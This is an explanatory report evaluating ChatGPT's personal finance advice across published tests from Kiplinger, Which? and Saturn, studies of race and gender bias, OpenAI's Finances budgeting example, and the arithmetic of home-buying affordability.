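The exam also leaves out much of an adviser's job. The real exam has 170 multiple-choice questions, each of which supplies the relevant facts. A ChatGPT user might ask whether she can afford to take a lower-paid job without mentioning her savings or her partner's income. An adviser has to notice what is missing, ask about it, and judge which of several sensible options suits her. This is presumably why certification also requires professional experience. Chatbots can reproduce the textbook rules and still apply them badly. MIT Sloan reported that AI models recommended overly sharp spending cuts to people who had lost their jobs, even when they had savings to live on.

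## How does ChatGPT do in tests without access to accounts?

Several independent tests published in 2026 resemble people's real questions about money more closely than the CFP exam does. None gave the chatbots access to accounts, and the tests' results differ widely. Kiplinger, an American personal finance publisher, judged chatbots' advice mostly solid, while the British software company Saturn counted more than half of the chatbots' answers as wrong. Much of the difference comes from how the testers marked the answers.

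Few testers name the version of ChatGPT they used. The only test reported to use GPT-5.5 covers just a choice between three investment portfolios, and no tester reports a result for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### Five household problems

Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, published on 20 July 2026, presented chatbots and certified financial planners with the problems of five fictional households. Other experts then reviewed the advice. The article includes ChatGPT's answers to three of the problems.

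The first was a request for a monthly budget from a single 35-year-old who earns $65,000 and spends 30% of it on rent. They owe $1,200 on a credit card, pay $300 a month on a student loan, and put 4% of their salary into a 401(k), a retirement account run through an employer. ChatGPT recommended paying off the card quickly and keeping the current student loan repayment plan. It also recommended raising the 401(k) contribution to at least 8% and cutting non-essential spending to 20–25% of the budget.

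Each step is reasonable, but they draw on the same money. Raising the contribution from 4% to 8% takes about $217 a month before tax, roughly the monthly payment needed to clear the card in half a year. Valerie Rivera, one of the planners, suggested contributing only enough to get the employer's full matching payment, typically 6% of salary. She also suggested looking for a better-paid job, because "you can only cut spending so far". ChatGPT recommended spending cuts without knowing what this person spent on anything except rent and the student loan.

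In the second problem, a 65-year-old with $1 million in savings wants to retire within a year, along with a spouse of the same age. ChatGPT told the couple they were in a "solid position". It suggested withdrawing 4% of their savings ($40,000) in the first year and raising the amount with inflation. It said they could take 5–10% more after strong market years and should temporarily take about 10% less in bad ones. It said they could also put 20–30% of the savings into an annuity, which pays a regular income.

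The planner, Juan HernandezAriano, was more cautious and suggested 3–3.5% a year. That comes to $30,000–$35,000, although Kiplinger prints $35,000–$40,000. He also wanted to divide the savings into four pots for different stages of retirement. Kiplinger found ChatGPT's and Gemini's advice close to the planner's overall and saw these pots as the only real difference.

But ChatGPT had no basis for calling the couple's position solid, because the question didn't include their spending or the size of their Social Security benefits. If they received $45,000 a year from Social Security and took $40,000 from savings, they would have $85,000 before tax. That would be comfortable if they spent $65,000 a year, but they would need to change their plans if they spent $110,000.

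In the third problem, a 75-year-old with a $1.5 million portfolio and a $750,000 home asked how to leave money to two adult children. ChatGPT said that federal estate tax was not a concern, because a married couple can leave $30 million tax-free. The amount was right, but ChatGPT wrongly added that the limit would later fall. An older law had scheduled a cut, but Congress cancelled it in 2025 when it set the current limit. ChatGPT seems to have combined the new figure with the old law's expiry date.

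This mistake wouldn't hurt the couple in the example, since even half the limit would cover their $2.25 million several times over. It could hurt a couple with $25 million, who might rush to give money away before a cut that isn't coming. State tax matters more for the smaller estate. Claude's answer mentioned that some states tax estates from as little as $1 million, while Kiplinger describes ChatGPT's answer as concentrating on the cost of long-term care. ChatGPT's answer also favoured selling the house. Claude's included a warning that if the home had gained more than $500,000 in value, selling could lead to a large tax bill that the family would avoid by keeping it until death.

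Kiplinger concluded that the chatbots' advice was "by and large" solid and followed common planning guidelines. This is useful evidence that ChatGPT knows the standard advice, but three answers are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. The article names no model versions and doesn't score the answers. The planners also worked from the same short written scenarios, so they had little of the information they would normally get from talking to a client.

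### Does ChatGPT ask for what it needs?

Kiplinger mainly criticized the chatbots for rarely asking follow-up questions. Jeff Judge, a planner who reviewed their answers, said AI "only answers the question that you ask". In the three problems above, ChatGPT would have given better advice if it had known the 35-year-old's spending, the retired couple's expected benefits, and the state where the older couple lived. A planner would normally ask about all three before recommending anything.

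The British consumer group Which? had a better experience when its researchers asked five AI tools how much they could borrow for a mortgage, without giving any personal details. ChatGPT asked for details including salary and deposit. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, a podcast about the test, Which? journalist Josh Wilson said the tools were generally good at asking for personal information but struggled more with questions that depended on it.

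Both findings could be right. Nobody can work out a mortgage limit without knowing the borrower's income, so that gap is obvious. A couple's $1 million and retirement date are enough for a plausible plan, so the missing spending figure is easier to overlook. ChatGPT may therefore ask for a missing fact when it can't say much without it, but not when the fact would only change its answer. Two small tests can't establish this pattern. If it holds, questions like the couple's are riskier for users, because an answer based on too few facts can still look complete.

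Good advisers also notice when a client has a fact wrong. In an earlier test, Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings or investment account, and the annual limit is £20,000. ChatGPT didn't correct the figure, and its advice could have led the user to break the rules.

Users can reduce both problems by asking ChatGPT to list its assumptions and any missing information before it makes a recommendation. ChatGPT may still miss a fact that would change its advice.

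### Fifteen common questions in Britain

Which? included the mortgage question in a wider test of the free versions of the five tools. It used search trends to choose 15 common questions on subjects such as pensions, debt, tax and insurance. According to Rowe's podcast, the researchers reinstalled the browser each time so that earlier questions wouldn't influence the answers. Specialists at Which? then marked each response out of 20 on five criteria.

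| Criterion | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Google AI Overviews | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 58% | 61% | 66% | 67% |
| Honesty | 65% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Relevance and usefulness | 58% | 56% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Clarity and context | 66% | 68% | 63% | 71% | 70% |
| Ethical responsibility | 54% | 47% | 60% | 60% | 69% |

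ChatGPT tied for last, both overall and on accuracy. Its 58% is an average mark, not the share of its answers that were correct. The test had only 15 questions, so each one counts for up to 6.7 points of the overall score, and a couple of bad answers could explain the eight-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini.

Some of ChatGPT's errors were serious enough to waste a user's time or money. It named a product that didn't exist when asked for the best savings rates. It sent a user who wanted to trace a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. When Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT said that insurers look at the past 60 to 180 days of medical history. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on this answer might fail to declare an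 illness.

The tools did best on questions with easily found answers, such as how equity release (a way for older homeowners to take money out of their homes) works or how much the state pension is worth. They struggled with savings rates, which can change from week to week. Wilson said the tools may not detect when the information they find is out of date.

OpenAI replied that it got different results in its own testing with web search enabled. But ChatGPT probably searched the web for at least some of the questions Which? asked too, since it cited US websites in its insurance answer and linked to a Reddit thread about council tax. Finding a web page doesn't help much if the page is about another country or is unreliable.

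Which? doesn't date its article or name the ChatGPT model it tested. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.5 in its reply, so the article must have appeared after that model's release in late April 2026. The answers could have come from GPT-5.3 Instant or its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, both of which scored well below GPT-5.5 Thinking on OpenAI's personal finance benchmark. The test is therefore better evidence of what free users were getting in ordinary chats than of how the model behind Finances performed at launch.

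### Saturn's 121 questions

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers far more questions. In a test published in September, the company asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects including debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. It ran each question up to five times, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently, and assessed more than 10,000 responses.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the results. The averages exclude one model that its maker had retired.

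| Models or questions | Answers Saturn counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best overall | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

The easiest questions covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. The hard ones had several parts and combined tax rules with precise figures. Some models got 99% of the hard questions wrong, and even Claude Opus 5 got 67% wrong, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

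Neither Saturn's summary nor Randall's article gives a figure for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, so any ChatGPT model in the test must have got at least 39% wrong. GPT-5.5 Thinking might have come close to the 49% average for paid models, but that is a guess.

The result for GPT-5.6 Luna is more useful now, because free users of Finances probably get a version of Luna. The "max" in the name presumably refers to the highest reasoning setting. If free users get a lower setting, their answers could be worse than those behind Saturn's figure.

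### What Saturn means by "wrong"

Saturn defined a wrong answer very strictly. A response failed if it left out even one figure, rule, warning or deadline that Saturn considered necessary.

A model can be right about most things and still fail often under this rule. Suppose an answer needs eight items, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will get all eight right 43% of the time, the same as Saturn's average pass rate. With 20 items, the pass rate falls to 12%, the same as on Saturn's hard questions. These item counts are invented, but the example shows that "57% wrong" doesn't mean that 57% of what the chatbots told people was false.

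Randall's breakdown of the failures supports this. Of the failures, 18.4% were omissions of a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were other kinds of incomplete answer. Invented rules made up 6.1%, outdated guidance 2.3%, and other errors the remaining 36%. If each failed response appears in only one category, excluding the incomplete ones would cut the average error rate from 57% to about 25%. Invented rules would affect about 3.5% of all responses.

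Some omissions do matter. In Britain, someone who sells a rental flat at a taxable profit normally has 60 days to report the sale and pay the tax. If ChatGPT calculates the tax correctly but leaves out the deadline, the user could face a penalty, so it seems fair to fail that answer. It would be much harsher to fail an answer for leaving out a warning the user doesn't need, but the overall percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

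The most alarming examples are false statements. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times coverage, describes two. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500 in tax. In answer to a question about student loans, a model falsely said that borrowers could stop repaying by moving abroad. The article doesn't identify the second model, so neither example shows that ChatGPT made this kind of error.

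Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which could lose business if people took their questions to ChatGPT instead. The figures could still be accurate, and Saturn's marking rule is clear enough for readers to judge. But the company chose both the questions and the required items, and either choice could make general-purpose chatbots look worse.

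### Why the verdicts differ

Saturn, Which? and Kiplinger could judge the same answer differently. If ChatGPT gave a retired couple a sensible withdrawal plan and explained the tax correctly but forgot one deadline, Saturn would fail the answer. An expert at Which? might take a few marks off for accuracy, and a planner reading it for Kiplinger could reasonably call the advice sound while noting the omission.

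The difficulty of the questions also matters. In Saturn's test, the error rate was 42 percentage points higher on hard questions than on the easiest ones, while the gap between paid and free models was 14 points. So for someone with a complicated tax question, paying for a better model probably helps less than having a professional check the answer. Saturn's hard questions required exact figures, whereas Kiplinger's were broad requests for a plan and allowed several acceptable answers.

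Which? and Saturn also tested chatbots on British rules, so their scores don't translate directly into error rates for the United States. Which? found that the tools often gave American information unless the researchers mentioned the UK. American users of Finances should see this kind of mistake less often, but they can still get outdated rules, as Kiplinger's estate tax example shows.

Together, the tests suggest that ChatGPT usually gives the standard advice but often leaves out details and sometimes gets them wrong. Such an answer can help a user who wants to understand the options. Someone about to file a tax return or move a pension needs complete details, so Saturn's strict standard is closer to the right one for them.

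### Does the advice change with race or gender?

Two people in the same financial position should normally get the same advice, even when several answers would be acceptable. In June 2026, Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini published a study in the Journal of Financial Planning that tested this. They gave seven chatbots three household problems, then repeated the problems, changing only the race or gender of the head of the household. According to Quartz (2026), the profiles were a White man, a White woman and an African American man.

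The researchers used free versions of the chatbots and submitted all their prompts in one week of August 2025. They therefore tested a much older ChatGPT than the one OpenAI offered when it launched Finances.

One problem was how much a 30-year-old earning $100,000 a year, with an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage, should keep in emergency savings. In *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, written for the University of Georgia, Peat (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for White men. Copilot and DeepSeek did the same, while Claude recommended $37,500 every time. Peat doesn't give ChatGPT's amounts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

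Chatterjee suggested that a chatbot might assume a man from a minority would take longer to find a new job and therefore need more savings. Keeping more cash isn't necessarily bad advice for someone who faces discrimination at work, but the person can't invest that money. If cash only keeps up with inflation and investments return 5% a year above it, keeping an extra $7,500 in cash for 30 years means giving up about $25,000 in today's money. A good adviser would ask how secure the person's job is instead of guessing from their race.

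The chatbots' recommendations also differed from one another, ranging from $19,500 to $37,500. Planners often suggest saving three to six months of expenses, and that rule alone could produce most of this range. Three months at $6,500 is $19,500, and six months at $6,250 is $37,500. The question gave the household's income but not its spending, so each chatbot had to estimate monthly spending and choose the number of months.

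The chatbots agreed more about how much a 67-year-old retiree should withdraw from savings each year. Peat reports that all seven recommended 4% for every profile. But Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some profiles, and White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, also says that five recommended 4% and two recommended 5%. Neither Quartz nor White names the two chatbots. On $1 million of savings, the difference between 4% and 5% is $10,000 in the first year.

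So 4% was the usual answer, though probably not unanimous. Agreement among chatbots isn't strong evidence that the figure is right, because the 4% rule is so well known that they could all be repeating it. White notes that many advisers now recommend withdrawing less, as people live longer and care costs rise.

### A test of GPT-5.5

A newer study, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), found no such differences in GPT-5.5. Researchers at Bond University in Australia created 1,000 investor profiles that varied in nine ways, including income, risk tolerance, gender and ethnicity. In May 2026 they gave each profile to GPT-5.5 five times and asked it to choose one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares.

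GPT-5.5 chose the same portfolio all five times for 89.2% of the profiles. Its choices depended mainly on the investor's risk tolerance and time horizon, as they should, and the researchers detected no effect of gender or ethnicity.

The study could still have missed small differences. For gender, it could reliably detect a change in the odds of a riskier recommendation by a factor of about 1.5, which in a borderline case would raise the probability from 50% to 60%. For ethnicity, the factor was about 1.8, or an increase from 50% to 64%. The results therefore count against large differences, but a smaller effect might still change the advice for an investor close to the line between two portfolios.

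The test also differed from ordinary use because the researchers connected to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's developer interface and listed the investor's finances, goals and attitude to risk in every prompt. They caution that race or gender could matter more in ordinary conversations, where users leave some of these facts out.

A study by researchers at MIT and Stanford gives some reason to take that warning seriously. They asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for financial advice, gave these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that women in the simulations ended up with about $50,000 less at age 60, or 4% of their wealth.

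About two-thirds of the gender gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto". The other third, roughly $17,000, arose because the models changed their advice when the researchers labelled the same prompt as coming from a woman. Taha Choukhmane, one of the researchers, said this difference could reflect bias or reasonable assumptions about differences in circumstances, such as life expectancy, and that the models should ideally tell users when they make such assumptions.

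The results of all three studies are consistent with the model relying less on assumptions about race or gender when a prompt contains the relevant facts. But the studies also used different models and questions, so GPT-5.5 may simply be less biased than the ChatGPT of August 2025.

### What account data could fix

Connected accounts would give ChatGPT some of the information it lacked in these tests. It could see what Kiplinger's 35-year-old spends on restaurants before recommending cuts, and it might see the card's interest rate. It could compare the retired couple's spending with their expected income if they told it what Social Security would pay. In the emergency savings problem, it could start from the family's actual expenses instead of a guess, which might also leave less room for assumptions about race or gender.

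There is some evidence that fuller information improves the advice. Vereckey reports that the models gave better advice when the MIT and Stanford researchers used more detailed prompts, which included the person's age, job status, income and savings. But these prompts also spelled out assumptions about matters such as retirement age and tax law, so the improvement may not come from the financial details alone. The researchers also supplied clean, accurate figures, while account data can be incomplete or mislabelled.

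Bank records would not have stopped ChatGPT from making its estate tax error or citing a savings product that doesn't exist, nor would they have stopped a model in Saturn's test from inventing a student loan rule. Avoiding those mistakes takes current and reliable outside information. Bank records probably wouldn't have helped with many of Saturn's hard questions either, because the difficulty was in applying several tax rules at once. Account data could even make such mistakes more convincing. If ChatGPT applies an outdated rule to a user's real balance, it will produce an exact dollar amount that looks personal but is wrong.

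These mistakes can also be hard to reverse. Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the British investment company AJ Bell, said clients have already asked some advisers whether unusual AI suggestions had caused them problems, 金融界 reports. She considered budgeting and looking for overspending less risky uses of AI.

Other facts can't come from a bank or a website. Rivera said that people planning an inheritance have to decide when to give as well as how much, since some parents want to see their children enjoy the money. HernandezAriano cared less about finding the perfect mix of investments than about choosing one the client could stick with in a bad market. Past trades might offer a clue about that, but not for a user who has never lived through a crash.

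Even in the simple budget problem, whether the 35-year-old should save 6% or 8% of their salary depends partly on how much their employer will match, which may not appear in the accounts. That information is normally in the employer's benefits documents, so ChatGPT would have to ask for it.

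## How good is the advice on budgeting and spending?

Connected accounts should help more with budgeting than with most other financial questions, because a user's bank and card records contain many of the relevant facts and a household budget rarely depends on tax law or the stock market. The public evidence is limited mainly to one example from OpenAI and two reviews by the same journalist. It suggests that ChatGPT is useful for finding and describing past spending, but that users should check its estimates of future savings.

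### What the accounts added

In OpenAI's launch example, ChatGPT answered the same request for a savings plan with and without access to the user's accounts. The account data changed which cuts it put first. Without access, it listed subscriptions as one of three high-impact categories, along with food and impulse spending. The accounts showed that the user had spent only about $420 on subscriptions and bills since 1 February, less than in any other category ChatGPT listed. With access, it suggested cancelling one or two subscriptions but called this "not the main plan".

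The general answer also left out transportation, on which the user had spent about $1,450. Someone following that answer might have cancelled streaming services to save $30 a month without looking at what they paid for parking and rideshares.

Account data mattered less for the practical tips. ChatGPT told the user with connected accounts to wait 24 hours before buying anything over $75, but it had recommended a similar 48-hour rule without seeing any accounts. Only the answer without account data included the useful suggestion to earn a little more through freelance work or by selling unused things. Someone who already spends modestly might gain more from that than from another spending limit. One of the planners in Kiplinger's test made a similar point about the 35-year-old's budget.

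The accounts mainly added dollar amounts. A dining cap of $450 a month would be strict for one person and meaningless for another, depending on what they spend now. ChatGPT had that information in this example, but the caps it set still don't match the savings it promised.

### Mild caps and large savings

At the user's average spending over the 98 days to 9 May, the caps and cancelled subscriptions would save about $240–$345 a month, not the $705 in ChatGPT's advice.

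The last two columns below show how low each cap would have to be, and how deeply the user would have to cut, to save the amount ChatGPT counted towards its total.

| Category | Saving ChatGPT estimated | Saving from its cap | Cap needed | Cut from average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $150–$250 | $53 | $303 | 40% |
| Shopping | $150–$250 | $88 | $188 | 52% |
| Transportation | $100–$200 | $50 | $300 | 33% |
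| Groceries | $100–$150 | $15–$124 | $542 | 19% |

To save $705, the user would have to halve their shopping and cut their restaurant spending by two-fifths. ChatGPT described the plan as practical "rather than a harsh budget", but the spending limits it set were too mild to produce the savings it stated.

The user spent $2,150 on groceries in 98 days (14 weeks), or about $154 a week, and ChatGPT recommended a target of $125 to $150. They would save roughly what ChatGPT estimated only if they spent $125 a week. At $150, they would save less than $4 a week.

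The transportation cap might save even less than $50. It excludes required repairs, but the $1,450 of past spending included car costs. If $300 of that was a repair, the rest averages about $357 a month, which is already below the $400 cap.

In the general answer, ChatGPT estimated that a few easy changes could often save "an extra few hundred dollars" a month. It had no information about the user's spending, yet this estimate is closer to what the caps would save than the more specific figure of $705.

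### Could a recent rise in spending explain the gap?

An average understates the savings if the user's spending has been rising. Suppose they spent $330 on dining in February, $450 in March, $650 in April and $190 in the first nine days of May. These add up to the $1,620 that ChatGPT listed for dining, and a $450 cap would save $200 a month compared with April, which is the amount ChatGPT counted towards the $705. ChatGPT did mention that dining was one of the easiest places for spending to "drift", which might refer to a rise like this.

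Spending on dining can't close the gap by itself, however. For ChatGPT's figures to be right, recent spending on dining, shopping and transportation would each have to be 22–29% above average. This is possible if, for example, the user had started going out more in the spring. But then the plan should have included monthly totals, so the user could judge whether April was the new normal or just an expensive month, after which spending often falls even without a plan.

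A simpler explanation, that ChatGPT ignored the nine days in May and divided the totals by three, doesn't work either. The caps would then save $385–$494 a month, which is still less than the $500 that ChatGPT told the user to move into savings automatically.

### Can the user afford the $500 transfer?

If the user has no other money to spare, the transfer would reduce their checking balance by about $155–$265 a month, even if they kept to every cap. Over the plan's three months, June to August, they would fall $465–$790 behind. They might notice only when a payment bounced or they had to put groceries on a credit card.

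But the user might have plenty to spare. ChatGPT mentioned a salary of $110,000, which for a single person is roughly $7,000 a month after federal taxes but before state tax, health insurance and retirement contributions. The plan's five categories add up to about $2,140 a month, around 30% of that, and the answer doesn't show where the rest goes.

This omission seems more serious than the arithmetic. A user with $1,000 left at the end of each month could start the $500 transfer without giving up any restaurant meals. But if rent and loan payments take everything else, the user couldn't afford the transfer even with the caps. A good planner would begin by comparing total income with total spending, which can also reveal a double-counted card payment. Before writing the plan, ChatGPT offered to look at "cash-flow patterns", but it didn't report any.

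Besides this promotional example, the launch post's only evidence on budgeting is a quote from an early tester, psychologist Richard K. Sohn, who said that connecting his accounts helped him find "a realistic monthly plan" for paying off the mortgage. OpenAI chose the quote and gave no figures. Sohn can't have followed the plan for long, because the quote appeared on the day Finances launched.

### A first review with real accounts

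In his TechRadar review of 1 July, Eric Hal Schwartz first asked ChatGPT how much he had spent eating out that year. ChatGPT broke the spending down by restaurant, including deliveries, and pointed out that it had gone up recently. Schwartz found this believable because he had been walking into town to eat more often in the warm weather. He also recognised several spikes as birthdays and family celebrations.

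Schwartz recognized the pattern, which is some evidence that ChatGPT got it right, but that doesn't confirm the total. The spikes could still have fallen on the birthdays if ChatGPT had missed one of his cards or counted some meals twice. He published no dollar amounts and didn't report comparing any of the answers with his statements.

He then asked what subscriptions he was paying for, and called the result one of the most practical moments of the test. ChatGPT listed his streaming, software and other recurring charges in one summary, and explained that they "appear consistently each month". That is a sensible way to recognise monthly subscriptions, but annual ones wouldn't fit the pattern, and people are probably more likely to forget those.

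Schwartz's third question was what had changed that month, and he had to explain that some large purchases were gifts. ChatGPT replied that the gifts accounted for "much of the increase", so his everyday spending had stayed relatively consistent. That conclusion depends on how much of the increase came from gifts. If his spending rose by $600 and the gifts cost $400, his everyday spending still went up by $200, and he would probably want to know why. ChatGPT had also just told him that his restaurant spending was rising. Both could be true, for instance if restaurants are a small part of his budget, but his readers can't tell without the amounts.

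### Savings after two months

Schwartz's follow-up for TechRadar, *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month*, appeared on 25 August. He also used connected accounts for this review, which is the more informative of the two because he acted on the suggestions and reported what he saved.

A couple of weeks after one man started using Finances, ChatGPT's weekly report flagged one of his streaming services as unusually expensive. The cause was an $11.99 add-on he had bought to watch one series and never cancelled. He also found a music app that had been charging him $9.99 a month since a free trial ended, nearly $60 in all. Cancelling both saved him $21.98 a month.

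ChatGPT also identified a $10 increase in Schwartz's internet bill, caused by an expired promotional rate, and wrote talking points for a call to the company. The company removed the increase. Finally, ChatGPT suggested picking up takeout instead of having it delivered, and Schwartz spent about $35 less over the next month.

These savings add up to $66.98, which matches the "about $67" Schwartz reported. The subscriptions and the internet discount alone save $31.98 a month, about $12 more than the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus.

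He would probably have kept paying for the music app without the review, since he had already done so for about six months. It's harder to say how much of the $35 came from ChatGPT's advice, because delivery spending varies from month to month and may have been high just before he made the change. But the amount is plausible. If delivery added $7–$9 to each order, picking up four or five meals himself would have saved about that much.

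Plus subscribers got Finances in late June, so if Schwartz was using his Plus account, he had already asked for a list of his subscriptions in the July test when the weekly report flagged the add-on. Either that list omitted the add-on, perhaps because it was part of a larger streaming bill, or he overlooked it. If he overlooked it, a short warning about one odd charge was more useful than a complete list.

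Neither review reports an error by ChatGPT, but Schwartz doesn't describe looking for any. He could easily spot an unwanted subscription on a list, but he would have had to go through his statements to find one that ChatGPT had missed.

The reviews provide little evidence about GPT-5.5. Schwartz didn't name the model, and OpenAI changed the models for Plus users on 6 August, midway through his two months. Ordinary budgeting software can also find recurring monthly charges. A language model adds more when it considers the user's explanation of an unusual purchase or prepares the user for a phone call, but an older model might have done those things just as well.

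### Describing the past and planning ahead

Reviewers and guides often treat all budgeting questions as one kind of task. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT can now analyze your bank account*, a guide for consumers, suggests more than a dozen questions to ask. Account data can answer some of them completely and others hardly at all:

| Suggested question | What account data can contribute |
|---|---|
| How much am I really spending on restaurants? | The whole answer, if the records are complete and correctly labelled |
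| Which subscriptions increased in price this year? | The whole answer, if the history goes back far enough |
| Which subscriptions do I pay for but rarely use? | The charges, but not how often the user watches or logs in |
| How much could I save if I cut dining out by 20%? | Average spending, from which the saving follows |
| How can I save $5,000 in the next year? | Income and past spending, but not what the user is willing to give up |

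The question about a 20% cut is safe because the user chooses the cut and ChatGPT only has to calculate the savings, which are about $100 a month for the user in OpenAI's example. The $5,000 question is much harder. The user must save about $417 a month, and ChatGPT has to propose cuts, estimate what each would save, and judge whether the user will stick to them. The caps in the $705 plan would actually save only about $2,800–$4,100 in a year, even though saving $705 a month would exceed the goal by more than $3,000.

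The question about rarely used subscriptions is risky in a different way, because ChatGPT may produce a confident list without any information about use. Schwartz could decide for himself because he remembered finishing the series and abandoning the music app. The same limit applies however ChatGPT gets the list of charges. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to audit my subscriptions* describes finding nearly $2,000 a year in recurring charges, some for services with similar benefits. That is their total cost, and the reviewer could save only the part spent on unwanted services. One of the suggested prompts asks ChatGPT which subscriptions the user would "miss the least", which only the user knows.

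Even a correct total can be hard to turn into advice when the categories are broad. Rob Berger's *Best AI-Powered Finance Apps* points out that most budgeting apps file every Amazon purchase under "shopping". Someone who buys detergent, cat food and school supplies from Amazon would seem to have a shopping habit, and a $300 cap would limit their spending on things they need. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT named Amazon and Target as places to cut back without separating necessities from impulse purchases.

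Some software can fill this gap. According to Berger, the budgeting app Monarch can download the description of each Amazon purchase, categorize the purchase with AI, and read receipts. Monarch users can also bring their data into ChatGPT through a separate connector. For someone who does most of their shopping at Amazon, this detail might improve the advice more than a better model would.

Forecasts fall between description and advice. OpenAI's help page suggests asking, "Am I on pace to stay within my grocery budget?" Suppose a user has a budget of $650 and has spent $300 in the first 10 days of a 30-day month. At that rate they will spend $900. But if $180 of the $300 went on a monthly trip to a warehouse store, their other spending is only $12 a day, and they will finish the month at $540, which is $110 under budget. ChatGPT could get this right by looking at previous months, or by asking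 the user whether they will make the large purchase again that month.

The evidence therefore supports using ChatGPT to describe past spending more than it supports relying on its plans. Schwartz recognised his own habits in the descriptions, although nobody has published a check of ChatGPT's spending totals against bank statements. The suggestions that clearly worked for him were mostly about fixed charges, where the saving is easy to predict because cancelling an $11.99 add-on saves $11.99. The saving from a spending cap is harder to predict because it depends on what the user would have spent without the cap, and ChatGPT got that wrong in most categories of the one plan that OpenAI published.

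To test the plans properly, researchers would recruit a few hundred people who want to save more and give a randomly chosen half a plan from ChatGPT. After three months, they would compare how much each group had saved. The comparison group is essential because people often ask for help after an expensive month, and their spending would probably have fallen without a plan. The researchers could also compare each person's savings with ChatGPT's prediction.

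Until someone runs such a test, users can check the predictions themselves by asking ChatGPT for their spending in each of the last few full months, excluding one-off costs, and subtracting the proposed cap from a typical month's spending. In OpenAI's example, four subtractions would have been enough to find most of the missing money.

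## How good is the advice on buying a home and on credit cards?

Apparently no one has published a test of ChatGPT's advice on buying a home or on credit cards that used connected accounts. TechRadar's two reviews with real accounts covered only everyday spending and bills. OpenAI has shown one home-buying plan and quoted one user who was paying off a mortgage. We can still work out what information a good answer would need and how much of it ChatGPT can get from connected accounts.

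### What OpenAI has shown

OpenAI's launch post includes an image of ChatGPT making a five-year home-buying plan from a user's finances and data on the Chicago housing market. Such a plan needs both account data and outside information, so the task suits the product. But OpenAI doesn't report that a lender or financial planner checked the plan.

Suppose a user wants to buy a home in five years with 20% down, and the home costs $400,000 today. If prices stay flat, she has to save about $1,330 a month, ignoring interest. If they rise by 3% a year, she needs about $1,550 a month, and at 5% about $1,700. Because nobody knows how much prices will rise, a good plan would give a range and update it every year. Connected accounts should help with the updates, because ChatGPT can check whether her savings are keeping up.

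Richard K. Sohn, the early tester quoted in the launch post, already owned a home and was paying off the mortgage. A payoff plan is easier to calculate than a plan to buy, because the balance is known and the rate usually is too. For example, on a 30-year loan of $327,000 at 6.5%, paying an extra $200 a month from the start would end the loan about six and a half years early and save roughly $106,000 in interest.

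Whether to make the extra payments is a harder question. Someone with a 3% mortgage and a savings account that pays 4% would do better, before tax, to keep the money there, and anyone with a card balance at 27% should almost certainly pay that down first. Sohn's quote doesn't show whether ChatGPT raised either point.

### What a home-buying answer must contain

To estimate how much a user can spend on a home, ChatGPT needs her income, all her debt payments, her down payment, the mortgage rate, and the property tax and insurance on the home. It also needs to know how much cash she wants left after the purchase. In the unconnected test by Which?, ChatGPT made a good start by asking for salary and deposit before estimating a mortgage, but those are only two of the details it needs.

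ConsumerAffairs suggests asking ChatGPT, "How much house can I realistically afford?", and argues that its answers can be much more personal than a traditional worksheet because it analyses real income and expenses. A buyer's accounts can show her income, savings and most of her debts, but not the tax on a home she hasn't chosen yet or the rate a lender will offer her.

A common starting point is the 28/36 rule, which limits housing costs, including the loan payment, property tax and insurance, to 28% of income before tax, and housing costs plus all other debt payments to 36%. Many lenders approve people above these limits, so the rule is a guide to prudent borrowing and doesn't predict a lender's decision.

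The monthly payment on a fixed-rate mortgage is

M = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the loan, r is the monthly interest rate (the yearly rate divided by 12) and n is the number of monthly payments. For a 30-year loan at 6.5%, r is about 0.00542 and n is 360. Each dollar of monthly payment then supports about $158 of loan.

A user who earns $110,000, the salary in OpenAI's savings example, and pays $300 a month on other debts has a monthly income of $9,167 before tax. The 28% limit allows her $2,567 a month for housing. The 36% limit allows $3,300 for housing and debts together, which leaves $3,000 for housing after her debt payments. The lower figure, $2,567, applies. If property tax and home insurance cost $500 a month, she has $2,067 left for the loan payment, which supports a loan of about $327,000.

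Here is how the answer changes if one of the facts is different:

| Change | Largest loan under the rule |
|---|---|
| None | $327,000 |
| She has another $400 monthly debt payment | $327,000 |
| She has another $700 monthly debt payment | $285,000 |
| The mortgage rate is 7.5% | $296,000 |
| Tax and insurance cost $800 a month | $280,000 |
| ChatGPT uses her take-home pay of $6,500 as her income | $209,000 |

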